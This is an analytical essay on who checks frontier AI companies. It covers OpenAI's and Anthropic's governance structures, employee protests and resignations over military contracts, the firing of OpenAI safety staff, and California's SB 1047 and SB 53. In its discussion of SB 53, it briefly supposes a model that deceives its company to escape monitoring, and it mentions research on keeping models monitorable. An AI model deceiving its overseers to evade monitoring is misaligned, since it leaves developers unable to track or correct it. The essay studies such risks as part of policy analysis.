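The public doesn't know whether the committee has ever stopped a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a delay until OpenAI had made certain changes, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI has described its pauses in 2026 as the company's own decisions. The agreement may also change. One observer told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

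Elon Musk tried to undo the arrangement in court. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He wanted the judge to dismiss both men and dismantle the for-profit company, and OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay the foundation up to $150 billion, Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day.

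Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the case therefore ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises. Musk was also a poor guardian of those promises, because he owned a competing AI company and would have gained from OpenAI's collapse. The attorneys general had achieved more without a trial. They had continuing legal authority over the charity, and OpenAI wanted them not to object to its new structure, so they could set conditions before the restructuring instead of asking a judge to reverse it afterwards.

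### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and they designed a different check. Since 2023, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has held a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of directors. Lawyers who had worked on the design called it "a kind of modest experiment" in a 2023 article, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

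The trust can now elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven co-founders in effect elect the other three, through a single share that carries just over half of the general vote. Four founders must agree to direct that vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that without such a majority, the share follows the public shareholders' vote, and that it disappears once the number of founders in their holding company has stayed below three for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

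Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, roughly 1.4% of the company, which were worth about $18 billion when it went public. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the special share lets them do so without losing any control. This weakens the link between their wealth and their votes, but a founder who keeps the pledge would still have nearly $4 billion that depends on the share price.

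The arrangement protects the founders from shareholders who want faster profits. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose, so it has some legal protection if its directors put safety first. But OpenAI's investors had no votes in 2023 either, and they prevailed over its board because money and staff could leave. Neither protection addresses that threat. Anthropic is better placed to survive it, since Mowshowitz estimates that the company has $131 billion in hand. But he also estimates that it has committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power, so it will need its investors again.

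The trust's own power is limited. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, in the filing, Anthropic says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block major decisions, but under terms that were still not public by late October. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit rule requiring even the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they might have to persuade their directors to overrule management or, if that failed, replace those directors, and the model could be released before they finished.

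They have also been slow to fill their seats. The trust appointed a director in April 2026, but another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by others. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie under the rules in force before the company went public. So for at least five months, the trust had the right to elect a majority, but its directors did not hold one. The directors may never have split along those lines, and the trustees may simply have been looking for the right person. But trustees who expected to need their majority soon would probably have filled the seat faster.

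Even with all its seats filled, the trust can't be sure of winning a dispute with the founders. For one of the trust's four directors, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve an appointment, or a removal without alleged misconduct, and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, Ifeng (2026) reported, citing TechCrunch. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

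If the trustees decided that Anthropic was moving too fast and wanted a board that would stop it, they could put new people in three of the seven seats. The founders would keep another three, and the committee could give the deciding seat to the employees. This is presumably why Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Anthropic's rules thus give its employees a formal role similar to the one OpenAI's staff seized for themselves in 2023. That could help safety, since Anthropic's employees appear to be more worried about AI than those of any other large developer and might side with the trustees. But they would be voting on whether to back outsiders against founders they chose to work for, and many own shares that could lose value if the trustees won.

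These rules are hard to change. Under the original design, a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust, and the required share was to rise as the technology became more powerful. As late as June 2026, Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust altogether. Since the company went public, changes have required substantial agreement among several parties, Stokel-Walker reports, and ordinary shareholders can't win a general vote against united founders. This makes it harder for investors to remove the safeguards, but also harder for anyone to correct them if the founders or trustees change for the worse.

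That is the main objection to Anthropic's structure. Frazier called the structure "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors. The current trustees are a global health leader, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this group looks suited to good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Such people may be good at noticing when executives are misleading them, which was the complaint at OpenAI. They would have more trouble deciding whether Ana's missing logs are a minor bug or a sign of something much worse, and might have to rely on the executives they are supposed to check.

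Anthropic's answer in the filing is that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Any structure requires trusting somebody, and seven people who left OpenAI partly over safety are a more reassuring choice than new shareholders. But at most a dozen people, counting founders and trustees, now hold nearly all the formal power, and outsiders have little way of finding out if their intentions change.

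### Which powers has anyone used against the company's interest?

The OpenAI board's right to dismiss its chief executive is the only one of these special powers that anyone has publicly used against a company's commercial interest. The dismissal lasted four days, and the official explanation was not about safety. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has appointed directors, but there is no public record of it opposing Anthropic's management, even when the company dropped its promise to pause even if other companies did not.

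Executives have a better record. Anthropic's leaders held out against the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, at the risk of losing a large customer, and later delayed training their next model. OpenAI's leaders stopped training twice. The executives at both companies could do this with the ordinary authority of running a company. So when a company visibly gave something up for safety, it was mostly because its executives wanted to. Boards, committees and trusts were meant to make safety depend less on what executives want.

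A veto can work even if nobody ever uses it. Suppose a company has a safety committee that can block a model's release. To the executive in charge, releasing the model is worth 10 points, postponing it voluntarily is worth 0, and a public veto is worth −5. If the executive thinks the committee will block the release with probability q, going ahead is worth 10(1 − q) − 5q, or 10 − 15q. The executive will therefore postpone voluntarily only if q is above two thirds. A committee with a reputation for strictness may never have to block anything, but if the executive expects it to give way, it will have no effect unless it actually blocks a release.

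OpenAI executives saw most of the directors who overruled Altman lose their seats within days, which must have lowered their estimate of q. The agreement with California's attorney general may have raised it again, because the committee could now cite a written power that a state official had insisted on.

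## What happened when employees objected, organised or left?

Most employees have no veto or board seat, but when they disagree with an institution they can object from within or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). An objection carries more weight if the people making it might leave, as OpenAI's board found in 2023 when nearly the whole staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. But if those who care most leave first, fewer people remain to object the next time.

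### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. They wanted Google to cancel it and promise never to build technology for war. Managers first defended the work, saying the software only flagged images for people to review. In June they told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out the following March. Days later Google published AI principles that ruled out building weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms.

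The petitioners got most of what they wanted, and it cost Google little. Leaked emails suggested that its work on Project Maven might grow to about $250 million a year, less than a quarter of one percent of the company's revenue at the time. But that October, Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles and partly because it lacked some of the required security certifications. The protest did less to restrain the Pentagon, which continued Project Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

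Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025, after six years and eight months, and Demis Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. Executives had always been free to delete the pledge, so its survival depended on whether staff could make deleting it painful. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that staff had become less able to do so. In the article, Laura Nolan, a former employee who had resigned over Project Maven, said that Google had learned from the protest and closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She added that layoffs had weakened tech workers generally, and that companies now thought AI might replace some of their engineers.

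### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

By early 2026, the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's contract ruled out domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late February, the Pentagon threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" unless it dropped those limits by the end of that week. Anthropic's leaders refused. As far as outsiders can tell, most of their staff agreed with them, so in this case the pressure came from the state rather than from managers.

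The Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth at first claimed that the ban covered even contractors' non-military work, so Anthropic could have lost many of its business customers. He later backed down, according to the researcher Alex Turner, who was then at Google DeepMind. Anthropic sued in March. Microsoft and a group of AI researchers at Google and OpenAI each filed a brief supporting it. In May, Anthropic was still challenging the label in court and remained the only leading AI company to have refused the Pentagon's terms.

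Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that a company can act on its convictions despite a strong incentive not to. The company risked far more than Google had in 2018, and it still went public nine months later. But the refusal may not show what staff can achieve elsewhere, because Anthropic's leaders didn't need anyone inside the company to force them to refuse. The military could also still get AI from other companies. OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline, and xAI and Google signed too.

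OpenAI staff protested against the company's military deal, some ChatGPT customers joined a boycott, and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that the contract seemed to guarantee that the military would not use the models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. He warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract, and that the rest might undermine that guarantee.

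### How Google came to sign

Turner (2026) recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he spent about two months trying to stop Google from signing a similar deal. Google had ignored petitions before, and he thought it wouldn't care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, but might care about ten people who were hard to replace, or even one. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who co-led work on its Gemini models. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

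Suppose, to use invented figures, that a contract is worth $500 million to a company and that each ordinary engineer who leaves costs it $1 million. If a hundred resign over the contract, the company loses $100 million, so it still signs. Now suppose that its best scientist has pledged to leave if it signs, and that losing the scientist would cost $2 billion. The company won't sign if it is sure that the scientist would leave. But if executives see only a 20% chance of that, the expected loss is $400 million, and they sign. The threat works only if they think the chance is above 25%, so it matters a great deal whether they believe the pledge.

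About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to act. Dean publicly signed the researchers' brief in support of Anthropic, and The New York Times reported that this made some Pentagon officials warier of Google. They remembered Project Maven and feared that Google might back out again. So the 2018 Maven protest still had some influence eight years later, even though Google had dropped the pledge that came out of it.

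Turner also used his holidays to write 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules. Under his plan, a review body would advise on contracts, and Google would have to tell all its AI staff each year about any cases in which executives had overruled the body. He suggested that Dean lead it, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner then messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the plan. They referred him to their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months.

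On 27 April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that Google couldn't monitor how the military used its AI on classified networks. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* describes the only safeguard left, in their view, as "trust us". That night, Turner learned from a group chat that Google had signed the contract.

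The contract says the military "should not" use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. According to Bullock, Google must remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. One DeepMind researcher said many colleagues still didn't know about the deal, because Google had never announced it internally.

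Turner resigned. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in Britain, had complained in the spring that the company responded to worried staff by encouraging them to trust its leaders. She also resigned, in October, over military contracts, not fears of an AI apocalypse, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

Dean left Google in August, on the same day that Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of DeepMind and became its chairman. Turner acknowledges that no public evidence shows Dean left because of the Pentagon deal. But Fortune (2026) reported that four current and former employees said the fight over defence contracts, along with delayed models and other departures, had left people wondering whether Google had "lost its way in the AI race". Overruling its staff may therefore have harmed Google, though only after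 it had signed the deal. Executives could have considered that harm in April only if people had said in advance that they would leave.

Hassabis had failed to win DeepMind a semi-independent structure inside Google. According to the Transformer version of Turner's essay, he told his biographer that he then focused on building trust, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety issue came up. Turner replies that the deal contained no binding concessions, and that a seat as valuable as Hassabis claims should have achieved more. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Turner doesn't know what Hassabis or Dean said to Pichai in private, so his account is better evidence about the contract than about how hard they tried.

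### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused, giving up shares that he thought made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

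Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to do so and had his signature on them. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promise and removed the threat from its exit paperwork. The change seems to have lasted, since several former employees have criticised OpenAI harshly and there are no reports that they lost their shares.

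OpenAI gave way quickly because the demand was precise, the documents were damning, and the company gave up almost nothing by agreeing. It also helped that the clause threatened the shares of nearly everyone who worked there. This gave even engineers who never thought about extinction a good reason to object, which most demands from safety-minded insiders don't do.

In June 2024, thirteen people, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six withheld their names. The signatories asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked them not to retaliate against employees who shared confidential information about risks with the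 public after other channels had failed.

OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate is important and pointed to its existing anonymous hotline. It later published its policy on raising concerns. This met some of the letter's requests, but OpenAI did not promise to tolerate leaks of confidential information about risks. Such a promise would be a bigger concession than dropping an unused threat, because the company would no longer decide by itself what outsiders learned. The demand is also harder to defend, since an employee can be wrong about a risk or reveal something that helps a rival or a hacker.

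### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, which again raised the question of what employees may tell outsiders. Two of them, the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed a safety programme and had coined the term "pacing", which *Pacing the Frontier* adopted.

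OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its policies. According to ABC News (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), OpenAI denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out" and said its work required a high degree of trust.

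Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that addresses each person's conduct separately. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI had asked to audit its handling of the attack. He says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. The three argue that close contact was part of his job and that OpenAI was still developing its policies for such an investigation while he did that work.

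Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that humans can follow their reasoning. The letter says that he consulted his managers, believed that senior people supported the work, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email so that she could help with recruiting. By her account, she asked the IT department to end that access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

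All three deny leaking information for a September article about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They say the article hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

Balesni thinks OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. That is possible, but so is OpenAI's account, since people can care about safety and still break reasonable rules on confidential information. Both accounts could be partly right. Even if OpenAI applied its rules strictly to everyone, safety staff who regularly talk to auditors and other companies would break them more often than engineers who talk only to each other, especially if the rules were unclear or changing. A company could then lose many of its most outspoken safety staff without anyone intending to silence them.

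When Forlini reported on the dispute, OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons. The missing facts include which messages or documents broke which rules, what warnings the three received, and what OpenAI's investigation found. It would be even more useful to know how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things. If a salesperson who opened the wrong email kept their job, Wang's dismissal would look much more suspicious.

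The dismissals can discourage others whatever their true cause, because colleagues don't know the cause either. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit embedded evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They did not ask for their jobs back. An embedded evaluator would learn much less about Ana's missing logs if Ana feared that answering a question might end her career. OpenAI could easily reduce that fear by publishing clear rules, without revealing anything about the three dismissed employees.

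### Two public resignations

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic at the start of October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that the resulting failures were becoming more dangerous as AI became more capable. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He objected to a way of working that had made the company successful, so better-intentioned staff would not be enough to fix it.

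Jacob Coxon attracted far more attention. He was little known and had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. The posts announcing his resignation had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). On 5 October he testified voluntarily and in person at a New York City Council hearing, where Kokotajlo and Turner appeared by video under subpoena.

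Coxon told the council that it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI if companies continued on their current path. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that he described their attitude as "move fast, break things, fix them later". He also said that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026). An inspector could check that claim, but not his estimate of the odds of losing control. The council's speaker called him a whistleblower, but his reported testimony was mainly a judgement about where the industry is heading, supported by what he had seen at work, rather than a disclosure that Anthropic had broken a law.

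Anthropic did not publicly treat Coxon as an enemy, and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown within days of his resignation. The timing suggests Coxon influenced Amodei, but Amodei had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July and may have written much of his essay before Coxon resigned. Coxon probably made it easier for executives to call for a slowdown, and may also have put pressure on them to speak. His influence on the training delays that followed is much less clear.

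### Which objections worked?

The table compares the cases on four things that might have helped the objectors. The ratings are rough, especially those for cost.

| Case | Narrow demand? | Staff hard to replace? | Public embarrassment | Cost of agreeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Mostly | Somewhat | Large | Small | Contract lapsed; weapons pledge lasted until 2025 |
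| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Yes | No, most had left | Large | Very small | OpenAI dropped the threat within about a week |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | No | Somewhat | Moderate | Moderate | Partly met |
| OpenAI's Pentagon deal, 2026 | Fairly | Unclear | Large | Moderate | Apology and a promise to renegotiate parts |
| Google's Pentagon deal, 2026 | Yes | A few were | Moderate | Large | Google signed |
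| Robinson and Coxon, 2026 | No | No | Very large for Coxon | Very large | Executives' support for slowing down; effect on decisions unclear |

The explanation that best fits the results is how much the company would have had to give up. Google's staff made a narrow demand in 2026 and still lost, while Coxon caused more embarrassment than anyone else but can't be shown to have changed a particular decision. Embarrassment seems to help most when the company can end it by giving up little. OpenAI could stop the criticism of its exit agreements by deleting a clause, but no company could satisfy Coxon without slowing down a great deal.

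The two protests at Google are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because both concerned a military contract at the same employer. The 2018 petition had 4,000 signatures, equal to nearly 5% of the roughly 85,000 people Google's parent company then employed. The 2026 letter had about 1,000 by early May, or about 0.5% of a workforce of roughly 190,000. The later protest was therefore weaker, and it was also more expensive to satisfy. In addition, several of Google's rivals had already signed, and the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing. Any of these differences might explain why Google signed, and two cases aren't enough to tell which.

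Irreplaceable staff have hardly tested whether they can force a company to change course. Nobody in these disputes is known to have told executives "I will leave if you sign" and meant it. Turner hoped that Dean would, but neither man has said publicly that Dean did.

All of these cases became public, which makes it hard to say how often objections succeed. Suppose that employees raise 100 concerns. Managers quietly accept 40, employees quietly drop 50, and 10 become public, of which 3 succeed. Someone following the news would think 30% succeed, but the true rate is 43%. If managers quietly accept only 5 and employees drop 85, the news is the same but the true rate is 8%. Google's recent withdrawal from bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, is a success that could easily have stayed secret. If Ana's manager had reduced her memo to a line in the launch summary, it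 would have been the kind of failure that the public doesn't hear about.

In May, some of DeepMind's staff in London began trying to form what would be the first union at a frontier AI company, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). After months of meetings, two unions asked a British government body in November to trigger a ballot, Bot Mutiny reported in *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official said managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides.

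At the start of December, the vote was expected soon, and the union would negotiate for about 1,200 people. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the union's organisers want an agreement that lets employees refuse certain work on ethical grounds, such as work on technology that automates killing. Employees who refused under that agreement would risk much less than Ana's colleagues, and they wouldn't need to wait for 29 others. But Google would have to agree to such a clause, and it could give the refused work to its engineers in California.

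## Does agreement among safety-minded people become public policy?

A law could give employees the right to refuse dangerous work whether or not Google agreed, and it could bind Google's rivals too. It could also slow every American company at once, so that none would have to slow down first. Safety-minded insiders can't pass laws, but they can tell lawmakers what they know. California has considered two AI safety bills by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The first failed even though more than a hundred current and former AI company employees publicly supported it. The second required much less and became law.

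### The bill that insiders supported

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required safety testing before release for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to The Hill. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely, Digital Trends reported. Developers would also have had to submit their safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

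The state assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 in August 2024. On 9 September, while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign it, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a letter supporting it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for them. The signatories included Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both left OpenAI that year, and the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah.

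Only 37 of the first 113 signatories were named employees of companies that opposed the bill. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* lists 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Leo Gao said OpenAI doubled in size every year. At that rate, 15 people in 2024 would be equivalent to about 60 in 2026, when 350 signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a much milder request that OpenAI had endorsed.

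OpenAI said SB 1047 would slow innovation, and Google, Meta and Microsoft also opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, and the resulting amendments made clear that the state would not punish a company unless its model harmed the public (Fortune, 2024). A company that skipped precautions but caused no harm would then have had little to fear. Anthropic did not formally endorse the final bill, but according to two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), it concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance and that complying was feasible. The two contrasted this with OpenAI's response, which they called fearmongering. Yet Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google, belonged to TechNet, a trade group that lobbied against the bill (The Nation, 2024).

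The opposition went well beyond large companies. Eight members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Fortune (2024) quoted the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who feared it would hurt smaller developers. The $100 million threshold exempted most of them, but some build on large models that other companies release for free, and the bill might have led those companies to stop releasing them. In a letter published by the think tank R Street, a coalition acknowledged that the bill's supporters had amended it in good faith, but argued that amendments couldn't fix a law that regulated the development of models (R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024)).

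Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, and he wanted rules based on better evidence. But he agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". So he shared at least some of the signatories' concern and still rejected the law they wanted. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which gave him a reason to worry about driving them away.

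### Why the second bill passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study how the state should regulate frontier AI. Wiener wrote SB 53 to put their recommendations into law. It passed the state senate 37 to 0, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Main duties fall on** | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers with revenue over $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
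| **Safety plan** | Required before training; sent to the attorney general | The company writes, publishes and follows its own |
| **Testing** | Required before release | The company reports whether and how it assesses catastrophic risks |
| **Shutdown** | The developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| **Penalties** | Liability for severe harm | Fines of up to $1 million |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protected | Protected |

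The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and listed further cuts Wiener had made to the bill. He removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and allowed companies to withhold risk assessments of their internal models from the public. The maximum fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties.

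The law would help Ana a little. If her model deceived the company to escape monitoring, and this materially raised the risk of catastrophe, the company would have to report it to the state within 15 days, unless the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. But the company could still release the model on Thursday and send the report the following week. It would also have to follow its own safety plan, but it could weaken the plan if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it explained why. A rule like this could have required the explanation, but couldn't have made Anthropic keep the promise.

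Support from insiders is one of at least three possible explanations for why SB 53 passed when SB 1047 failed. The employees' letter can't have made the difference, because it was written for SB 1047. The committee's summary of SB 53's supporters mentions unions, civil society, AI safety groups and Anthropic, but no group of AI company employees. Insiders probably mattered more through their ordinary work, because safety staff had helped write the companies' own safety policies, and Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments".

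SB 53's narrower text explains more of why Newsom signed it after vetoing SB 1047. It dropped most of what companies had fought in SB 1047, including the shutdown duty and liability for severe harm. It kept the whistleblower protections, which the technology giants had said little about in 2024, according to The Markup (2024). Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047, its focus on the largest models, can't explain the different outcome, since SB 53 also puts its main duties on developers of those models. His complaint about strict standards fits better, because SB 53 doesn't set any. He had also commissioned the report SB 53 was based on, so rejecting the bill would have been awkward.

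Companies also resisted SB 53 less than SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it, and a spokesperson for Meta called it "a step" towards regulation that balances safety with innovation, as TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* reported. But two business groups opposed the bill, and three more, including TechNet, opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The legislature had also passed SB 1047 despite company opposition, so to stop that bill, opponents needed to persuade only the governor.

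It is hard to tell whether SB 53 passed because companies accepted it or because it was narrow, since Wiener narrowed it to reduce opposition. He had also amended SB 1047 without winning over most of its opponents, so amendments alone weren't enough. SB 53 most likely passed because it required so little of companies that they had no strong reason to fight it. If so, Anthropic's and Meta's support was mostly a result of the narrower text rather than a separate cause of the bill's passage.

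### Safety-minded officials

In his veto message, Newsom cited the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was developing guidance on national security risks, as an example of the expert work he wanted. Eight months later, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick accused earlier officials of using national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

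Staff at both institutes kept much of their technical work. The British institute continued to study how people could lose control of advanced AI, and that July it announced a £15 million project to fund alignment research. CAISI continued to test models, by agreement with companies, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Officials could keep the work that ministers saw as protecting national security, just as researchers at OpenAI found it easier to get resources for work that improved the product. But the officials lost control of their institute's purpose, and neither institute had ever had the legal power to stop a company from releasing a model.

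The government's orders to companies were no more secure. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order placing duties on AI developers. PPC Land reported that in June 2026 he signed his own order setting up a voluntary review of new models. But it gave the central role to the National Security Agency, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), rather than to the civilian institute that had been testing models for longer.

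### The pressure against regulation

The June order shows how much one person with access to the president may achieve. CGTN (2026), citing Politico, reported that David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, phoned Trump to warn that the order would slow innovation and help China. White House staff had believed that Sacks supported it. Trump had postponed the order in May, and the version he signed on 2 June gave the government 30 days instead of 90 to review a model, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Others in the industry were lobbying too, so the call may not have been decisive. But Sacks could speak directly to Trump, which almost none of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could do.

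Companies also have more reason than citizens to spend money fighting over regulation. Suppose a bill would cost five companies $200 million each, but would be worth $100 to each of 39 million Californians, or $3.9 billion in total. Each company could sensibly spend tens of millions to defeat it. A resident has only $100 at stake and almost no chance of changing the result, so most would not even write a letter. This is the same collective action problem as at Ana's company, but with millions of people in her position.

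In August 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were backing a new network of political groups, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. The network opposed strict AI regulation, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law who was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards, so companies were funding both sides. Such spending can matter even when it doesn't decide an election, because a legislator who saw Bores targeted might choose not to sponsor a bill. Bores himself, however, was still calling for a slowdown in September.

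Some opponents of pacing had arguments that don't depend on money. On the day employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in The Wall Street Journal that it was dangerous to believe AI could be safe only if very few people controlled it. His chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement and warned that society might not be ready for the pace of AI's advance. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, presents the two views together. Meta did not endorse the statement despite Zhao's signature, because Zuckerberg decides what Meta endorses.

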